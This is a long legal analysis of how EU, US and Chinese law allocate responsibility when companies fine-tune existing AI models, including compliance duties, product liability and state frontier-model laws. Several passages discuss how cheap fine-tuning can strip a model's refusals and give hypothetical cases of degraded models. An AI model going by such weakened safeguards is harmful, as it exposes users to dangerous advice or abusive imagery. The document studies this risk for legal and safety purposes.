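When a company takes over a finished system under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate with its successor. The July amendments spell out what this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted access for testing and validation.

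The tendency of refusals to weaken under fine-tuning ought to count as a known failure mode.

The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general chat systems have another reason to exclude high-risk uses, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a system presented as suitable for everything counts as intended for high-risk uses too. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's marketing promotes such uses. A vendor whose terms and marketing both exclude high-risk uses can stay out of the high-risk rules and need not supply documents for its customers' recruitment projects under this provision.

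The recruitment firm, by contrast, downloaded a model, so Article 25(4) applies. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release them under an open licence.

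Article 25(4) appears to oblige the developer of an ordinary open-source model to agree on what information it will supply, even though Article 53 exempts the same developer from preparing documentation for companies that build on the model. Such an agreement would also be hard to arrange, because the developer of a popular open-weight model may have hundreds of thousands of downloads and not know who made them. A licence with standard documentation attached might be enough, but Article 25 does not settle this.

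The amendments also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. Both sides have a duty to make the agreement, so on a literal reading the firm could be in breach because a large developer did not respond to its requests. Fining the firm for that would be absurd, and an authority would probably look at the developer first. Schnurr also raises the possibility that a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses must still help when its product ends up in one, because Article 25(4) has no waiver like the one for finished systems.

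Article 25(4) also partly closes a gap in the rules for models, which would let the recruitment firm sell its fine-tuned weights without warning the buyer that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. If the buyer were building a hiring system, the firm would at least have to agree with the buyer on what information to provide, and a careful buyer would ask for safety tests run after fine-tuning.

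### Relief for a firm of twelve

The Act lets small and medium-sized companies supply the technical documentation in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce. Their quality management system only has to be proportionate to their size, and most can comply with some parts of it in a simplified way. Before July 2026, simplified compliance with the quality management requirements was open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff under EU definitions. The recruitment firm has twelve staff, so it would not have qualified then, but it does now, provided it has no partner or linked companies.

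The relief does not cover the safety requirements. The firm must still achieve the accuracy and robustness appropriate to a tool that affects people's careers, however few people work on the tool. Small companies do face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, their maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €1.5 million could therefore be fined at most €45,000 for such a breach.

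### Dates, and tools already on sale

The July amendments postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lighter duties apply sooner. Since August 2026, for example, providers have had to mark text generated by newly marketed systems in a machine-readable way.

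The recruitment firm may be able to avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that the provider may keep selling copies of the same type and model while the design stays the same. If the firm launches in November 2027 and never changes the tool, it might never need a conformity assessment. As an exception, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

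The exemption gives the firm a reason not to fix a flawed model. Suppose the firm discovers in 2028 that its tool no longer refuses most of the requests it once refused. Retraining the model to restore those refusals might count as a significant change in design. If so, the firm would have to produce the whole file. Adding an output filter might be a smaller change. The amendments do not define how large a change must be to count as significant. They also use a different phrase from "substantial modification", so it is uncertain whether the two tests match.

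### Fine-tuned image models

From 2 December 2026 the Act bans certain AI systems that produce sexual content, whether or not they are high-risk. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Systems already on sale are not exempt. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists EU and UK investigations into sexualised images made with tools such as X's Grok as part of the background to the ban.

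A company may not market a system intended for making such material. It also may not market a system with another purpose if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and producing the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can reach without significant technical modification. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

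In a hypothetical case, a fashion company fine-tunes an open-weight image model on its catalogue and sells an app that shows customers in new clothes. The original model refused to undress people in photographs, but the fine-tuned model often complies. The company didn't intend this and never checked for it. Any user can get these images by typing a request, without any technical modification. Unless other safeguards in the app reliably stop them, the company may not sell it in the EU. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

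Under this ban, the loss of refusals matters in itself. The company cannot rely on the original model's safeguards if its own training removed them, however little compute that training used. It could comply by restoring the refusals or by putting a reliable filter around the model. The ban applies to employers and other deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material.

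Whether the upstream developer is responsible depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If fine-tuning always counts as significant, a developer that releases an image system with working safeguards is not responsible for what others can train it to do. But if an hour of training on a few dozen pictures removes those safeguards, someone could argue that the modification was trivial and that the developer should have made them harder to remove. The recital on safeguards says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. This suggests some leniency towards developers that no longer control the copies of their systems.

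It is less clear whether the ban covers people who upload only fine-tuned weights, because it applies to AI systems, and weights without an interface or other components are normally only a model. A company that builds an app around the weights would clearly be covered, and an uploader who sells them with a ready-made interface probably would be too. The ban on marketing would not cover a hobbyist who shares the weights outside any commercial activity, but criminal law might still apply.

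Testing for compliance can itself create legal risk. To check whether a fine-tuned model still refuses to produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to request it, and the model may produce it if fine-tuning has removed its refusals. The AI Act allows for legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a fine-tuner should find out what its own country permits before running the test.

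## Liability for harm caused by a modified product

A person injured by a fine-tuned model has to sue for compensation, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims. In the EU, one basis for suing is product liability law, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries its defective products cause even if it was not careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and adds software to the definition of a product. It covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet.

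The new rules apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Law firms often write "after 9 December", which was the wording before a correction in May 2026. That wording would have left a product launched on 9 December itself covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Directives generally bind companies only through national law, and most member states are behind on passing theirs. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two countries that had finished, Hungary and Croatia, and twelve that had started. The other thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Its two finished countries do not include Germany, which published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, courts will probably have to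 interpret the old national law to fit the directive. The UK is only consulting on whether to treat software and AI as products and expects a final report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Whether or not it fine-tunes the model, the recruitment firm is the manufacturer of its tool for the same reasons that it is the provider under the AI Act.

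A separate rule covers companies that start from a finished product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use commercially, counts as a manufacturer too. An example would be a consultancy that buys the recruitment tool, fine-tunes it on its own clients' records and resells it. Where product safety law, such as the AI Act, already defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise the change must meet two conditions:

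- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product riskier, or dangerous in a new or different way.

Neither condition refers to compute. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals would usually meet the second, however short the training run. Whether it meets the first is less certain, because a developer that releases weights for others to fine-tune has presumably foreseen that they will. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a German trade article, suggests that training an AI on one's own data could well be enough.

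"Outside the manufacturer's control" is harder to apply. A manufacturer has control over a modification if it makes the change itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else making it. Open-weight licences normally permit modification, so an injured person could argue that the upstream developer consented to the fine-tuning and is liable for the result. Under the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), however, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. But that recital is about adding components, and expressly permitting modification goes further than failing to prohibit it. A court would probably hesitate to hold a developer liable for thousands of changes it never saw, though the text does not rule it out.

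Hosted fine-tuning looks like a simpler case because the provider makes the change itself and can usually update the model afterwards, so the modification seems to be within its control.

### The rejected applicant

Suppose that fine-tuning on old correspondence taught the recruitment tool to mark down people over fifty, and that a well-qualified applicant loses a job because of it. She cannot claim under the directive, even if the firm admits that the tool is defective. The European Union limits compensation to these kinds of damage:

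- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Her lost salary is a purely economic loss, and under the recitals, neither such loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. The employer cannot claim for a bad hire either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

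The job applicant might have a claim if the rejection, or an abusive letter from the tool, made her ill. The illness would have to be medically recognised and certified, and serious enough to affect her general state of health. She could then recover losses caused by the illness, such as the cost of therapy or income lost while she was unable to work. She still could not recover the salary of the job she did not get, because she lost it through the rejection, not the illness.

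The directive does not affect other claims, so she could still rely on national discrimination law, data protection law or ordinary fault-based liability. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in fault-based liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the EU's main law on compensation for defective software does not cover the harm that a recruitment tool is most likely to cause.

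### The health chatbot

A fictional health company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on conversations from patient forums and sells it as a chatbot. A user describes chest pain and breathlessness. The original model would have declined to diagnose him and told him to call an ambulance, but the fine-tuned model suggests rest. He waits a day and suffers permanent heart damage.

A Florida pastor has made a similar allegation in a California lawsuit against OpenAI, the model's own developer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

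In the EU, the injured user would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He could succeed against the health company without proving anything about the fine-tuning. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable uses and the people it is meant for. People with worrying symptoms are likely users of a health chatbot. An on-screen notice saying "not medical advice" would not be enough, because the European Union holds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

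The company's best argument may be that the harm came from information. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a publisher is not liable under these rules for the contents of an e-book. The user could reply that he is complaining about software that generated a dangerous answer to his particular question. The directive does not settle the point, but the user's reply seems stronger, since AI systems are products under the recitals and a chatbot does little except produce text.

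### Proving what the tuning did

The user does not have to mention the fine-tuning, but it could be his best evidence. The original model is open-weight, so an expert could download it and ask both versions the same questions. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, but the comparison would show that a safer answer was possible and that the company had started with a model that gave it.

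The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once the user shows that his claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the training data and any safety tests. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. In Germany the court can also order third parties to disclose evidence, and A&O Shearman lists suppliers among them. An upstream developer might therefore have to produce its test results for the original model even if it is not sued, although it could refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

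A company that never tested its model has no test results to disclose. A court can make it compile or sort existing records, but the disclosure rules do not require new experiments. Skipping the tests is still a poor strategy. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The user does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut the presumption, but without test results it would have little evidence to use. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions of the rule, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

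Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's testing duties for high-risk systems apply, a failure to test the chatbot properly could therefore help the user in court if the chatbot counted as high-risk.

The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. Researchers have reported since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so this defence would fail even if the company had never heard of the problem. The company could also argue that the user was partly at fault for ignoring obvious symptoms, which might reduce his compensation.

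Under the third defence, someone who has modified a finished product is not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works well for a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old, faulty door, but a neural network has no such separate parts. Even when fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, the two sets produce answers together. The most convincing proof would be a test showing that the original model gave the same dangerous advice, so a fine-tuner that tested both versions before release would find this defence much easier to use.

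The health company may not be able to use it at all. If a court treats the chatbot as a new product with the downloaded model as a component, the company is an ordinary manufacturer and is liable for defects in the components it chose to include. The directive does not specify when fine-tuning counts as modifying a product and when it counts as building a new one.

### Whether the upstream developer also pays

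The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The user could sue either company for the full amount, and the company that paid could then try to recover a share from the other. A contract can divide the cost between the two companies but cannot limit what they owe the user.

To hold the upstream developer liable, the user needs to know what the tuning did, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it released its product. In this example the original model gave safe advice, so the developer has a good defence unless the modification was within its control.

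| Situation | Health company | Upstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on downloaded weights caused the bad advice | Liable | Probably not liable |
| The original model already gave the bad advice | Liable, unless it is only a modifier and proves that tuning did not affect the defect | Liable if it supplied the model commercially |
| The developer tuned the model on its own servers, which caused the bad advice | Liable | Probably liable too |
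| The developer supplied free and open-source software outside any commercial activity | Liable | Not liable |

The user could also argue that the original model was defective because fine-tuning could so easily remove its refusals. Fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of an open-weight model, and the developer could have known the risk. But there is a limit to how much safety the public can expect. The argument would be stronger if other developers had found a practical way to make refusals survive fine-tuning and this developer had ignored it.

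The last row of the table depends on what counts as commercial. The European Union includes products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned health model for no commercial purpose would be exempt, but a company that builds an app around that model would be liable for its defects. A large company that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid services would have a weaker claim to the exemption than the hobbyist. It might argue instead that weights alone are not a product, because the recitals treat "mere source code" as information and do not mention weights.

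### Reasonable care in the United States

In the United States, an injured person can often sue for both negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, the person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A product liability claim focuses on the product itself, for example whether its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate.

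A company can be negligent about a risk it did not know about, if a reasonable company in its position would have known. Williams and colleagues point out that the risks a fine-tuner introduces may be easier to foresee than an upstream developer's, because the fine-tuner often knows the field in which people will use the model. The health company knew that patients would describe symptoms to its chatbot. It could argue that, as Fraser and colleagues suspect, most fine-tuners do not know that tuning weakens refusals. Common practice is relevant evidence, but an American court can find that a whole industry has been careless. By 2026 the research had been public for three years, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for a company selling health advice, though it might be a better one for a shop that tuned a model to write product descriptions.

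How much care is reasonable depends on the risk and the cost of reducing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the health company could prevent a 1% chance of a $2 million injury by spending $5,000 to test both versions of the model and correct any problems it found. The expected loss is $20,000, so skipping the tests would be negligent. Companies rarely know these probabilities, but the comparison suggests why a health chatbot needs more testing than a tool for writing slogans.

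For the health company, reasonable care would probably mean asking both models the same questions about emergencies and repairing or filtering the new one if it did worse. It would also mean delaying the launch if neither fix worked, and acting on complaints after the launch. Williams and colleagues propose voluntary guidance under which a fine-tuner that suspects it has increased the risk assesses the model, and releases it only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Negligence law could demand more, because it also covers a fine-tuner that should have suspected an increased risk but didn't.

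The injured user would still have to show that proper care would have prevented his injury. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety varies with the test, so the company could argue that a standard set of harmful requests would have revealed nothing about chest pain. Claimants therefore have good reason to focus on tests drawn from the product's own field.

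### Chatbots as products in American courts

Under product liability, the user might not have to prove carelessness and could use the original model as evidence that a safer design was feasible. But American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a chatbot made by Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court found the chatbot to be a product for those claims because they focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question remained open. These accounts are largely compatible because a ruling at that stage decides only whether a claim may proceed. The parties settled before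 the court reached the merits.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and they blame a design that flatters users. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, and if the court agreed, the product claims would fail. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in October in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide to continue, but according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling addressed parallel lawsuits rather than whether ChatGPT is a product.

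None of these cases concerns a company that fine-tuned someone else's model, but they are relevant to one. If a chatbot's design features make it a product, a fine-tuner that changed those features would be an obvious defendant. If courts accept that chatbots are services, people injured by a fine-tuned model would have to rely mainly on negligence.

American product liability law would help the rejected applicant little more than the EU directive would. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. The applicant would need to use employment discrimination law instead.

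Some plaintiffs argue that a defendant that broke a safety law was negligent for that reason alone. Plaintiffs in four of the eight cases described in the motion to coordinate the California litigation made this argument using the state's criminal ban on aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). A claimant could try the same argument against a fine-tuner that skipped safety tests, but only in a state whose law required the fine-tuner to run them.

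## US state laws on AI developers and modified models

In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill on the AI models that are most expensive to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill is still the most complete US attempt to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the companies that modify it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on the most advanced models, while Colorado regulates automated tools according to their use.

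### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became a developer, with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

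SB 1047 set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP. This was 30% of the original compute for the smallest covered model, close to the EU's one-third criterion, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that an earlier draft moved responsibility to the fine-tuner once it used more than 25% of the original compute.

A developer had to write a safety protocol, test its model before release and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harm meant disasters, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It did not include harms such as a hiring tool unlawfully rejecting applicants. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report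 safety incidents within 72 hours.

A fine-tuner below the threshold had no duties as a developer, and the upstream developer remained responsible for what the bill called derivatives of its model. The upstream developer's protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The bill voided any contract clause that passed this developer's liability to customers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

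The bill's definition of a derivative has an odd gap. The clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP but cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this clause omits a copy fine-tuned for $200, which can be more than enough to remove refusals. This was probably a drafting mistake. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* says the original developer is responsible for all fine-tuning below $10 million, which is more sensible. A court might have reached that result through the clause on copies combined with other software, or by finding that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

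The recruitment firm would have had no duties under SB 1047. The model it fine-tuned was trained with about 1/140 of the compute required for a covered model. Even if that model had been covered, the firm's fine-tuning would have used one ten-millionth of the threshold for fine-tuning compute.

### The objections from open-model developers

Open-model developers objected mainly to the duties for derivatives. A Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that Meta probably cannot stop others from using fine-tuning to remove its models' refusals, so it might be able to comply only by keeping its weights private. A letter on the website of the House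 Science Committee Democrats (2024) predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, which smaller companies depend on.

AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked the legislature to limit the bill's duties to cases where the developer has control. Mozilla (2024) also proposed narrowing them, arguing in a letter that responsibility should reflect each actor's ability to cause or mitigate harm. Either principle could move some responsibility to the fine-tuner, but the bill gave a small fine-tuner none.

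Supporters replied that the duties were narrower than critics claimed. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that a developer would be liable only if its model materially helped to cause the harm, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. This limit would do little to protect a developer of covered models, since few attackers could build a $100 million model themselves.

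A better reply is that the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. A careful developer would test an open-weight model as if its refusals were gone. If the model could then help someone kill thousands of people, the developer should not release it. Otherwise, losing its refusals would not create a critical harm. This standard would still have stopped some open releases, and Understanding AI reports that some supporters thought it should.

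The bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that a developer controlled, as thezvi points out, although critics also said that open models could not meet it. He concedes that the other copies could be a serious problem in practice.

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned that a regulator could change the fine-tuning threshold and force small teams to hire auditors. The version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set that threshold in FLOP alone. The August amendments largely answered this objection. They added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower, and, according to Calvin, made clear that only a fine-tuner's own spending counted towards it.

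In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He did not mention open models or fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is one way to make a specialized model, and the bill would not have covered a small model fine-tuned for a dangerous task.

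### The laws that passed

California nevertheless kept the compute threshold when it enacted SB 53 a year after the veto. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

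SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", who must have trained a frontier model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train it. Compute that someone else used therefore seems to count towards the model's total but not the fine-tuner's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version also covered models made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The state removed that provision in March 2026 and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like California's, New York's definition counts the compute used for fine-tuning.

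Whose compute counts is less clear in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert, describes a frontier developer simply as a person who has trained a frontier model. Under that wording, someone who fine-tunes a model already above the compute threshold might count as a frontier developer. But New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so a court would probably follow California's definition.

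Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A version of the bill from before it became law, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, counts fine-tuning in the same way. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This seems to mean the developer's own compute, but California's wording is clearer. Illinois's main addition is a compulsory independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

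All three laws impose their heaviest duties only on "large" frontier developers. California and Illinois define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and California includes affiliates' revenue in that total. New York originally defined large developers by compute but now defines them by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

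In California, a small company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report, notify the state of critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only a large developer has to publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The threshold depends on revenue, so a start-up with a billion dollars from investors but few sales would count as small.

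| Law | Does fine-tuning compute count? | Does someone else's compute count? | Below the revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Not towards the fine-tuner's threshold | No revenue threshold |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Towards the model's total, but apparently not the fine-tuner's | Short report, incident reports, no misleading statements |
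| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Probably as in California | Lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Probably as in California | Lighter duties |

The recruitment firm has no duties under any of these laws, and neither does the software company that exceeded the EU threshold. Even including the original training, the software company's model took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one-ninetieth of 10^26.

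### A small company with a frontier model

Suppose a security company with fifteen employees downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The company fine-tunes it on records of past break-ins, using 10^21 FLOP. The fine-tuned model helps with cyberattacks that the original refused to assist.

The fine-tuned model is still a frontier model in California, because its total compute includes the original training. But the company that fine-tuned it used 100,000 times less compute than the threshold, so it is apparently not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", so a regulator would have only a weak argument that it should count the original run because the definition of a frontier model does. To exceed the threshold with a model of 400 billion parameters, a fine-tuner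 would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

Even if a court in one of the three states accepted the regulator's argument, the company would still have less than $500 million in revenue. In California it would have to publish the short report, which doesn't have to include test results, so it could comply without checking whether its model still refused harmful requests.

SB 53 requires a large upstream developer to assess the catastrophic risks of deploying its model, and it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification. A thorough assessment should therefore consider what others could do by fine-tuning the model. But SB 53 does not expressly require this, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to describe how they tested for the risks of later modifications.

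There is another gap when companies split the training. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. On the same reading, the model is a frontier model under California law, but neither company is a frontier developer.

California could close these gaps later. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

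### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring, regardless of how much compute was involved. Anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system became a developer under the act. A deliberate change counted if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, with exceptions for some changes planned in advance. An employer that fine-tuned a hiring tool on its own biased records might have met this test even if the training took only an hour.

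The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The state postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

SB 26-189 covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. The recruitment firm's tool would normally qualify, making the firm a developer and its clients deployers. An employer that fine-tunes the tool should check how the new law defines a developer, because the 2024 test may no longer apply.

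The new law requires less of both. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to work out which of their hiring tools the law covers and what notices, records and review processes they need. The firm's clients will probably ask for help with this.

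Colorado law may offer more to an applicant over fifty whom the tool unlawfully marks down than product liability law does. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* explains that developers and deployers can both be liable under existing discrimination law, according to their relative fault. If the firm's fine-tuning made the tool prefer younger applicants, the firm should bear a larger share. If a recruiter instructed the tool to reject older people and it did, the employer would probably bear most of the fault, though the firm might share it if fine-tuning had removed a refusal. Neither the firm nor the employer can use an indemnity clause to escape liability for its own discrimination. The firm therefore has reason to test its tool for bias even though the law no longer requires an impact assessment.

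### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden any of these laws. Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump's administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none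 of these measures is a statute. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers, as well as generally applicable law, which should include negligence.

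If courts read "developers" to include fine-tuners, states could not require a small fine-tuner to publish its safety tests, and the federal law would not require it either. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she has not released the full text. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take.

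## China's filing and security assessment for services built on existing models

China's rules on generative AI depend on who can use the service, and they don't exempt fine-tuners who use little compute or earn little revenue. Seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. According to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, Article 1 lists their aims as promoting the technology's healthy development, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting people's rights. A company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public must usually complete a safety test and a government review before launch.

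### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider can be an organization or an individual, can offer the service through a chat window or an API, and need not have trained the model. Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt while they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

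The Measures do not define "the public". In a commentary published soon after they appeared, the law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that the exemption is narrower than it looks:

- A service sold only to businesses may still count as public if those businesses use it to serve the public, for example as a customer service bot.
- A trial version may count once it has enough users.
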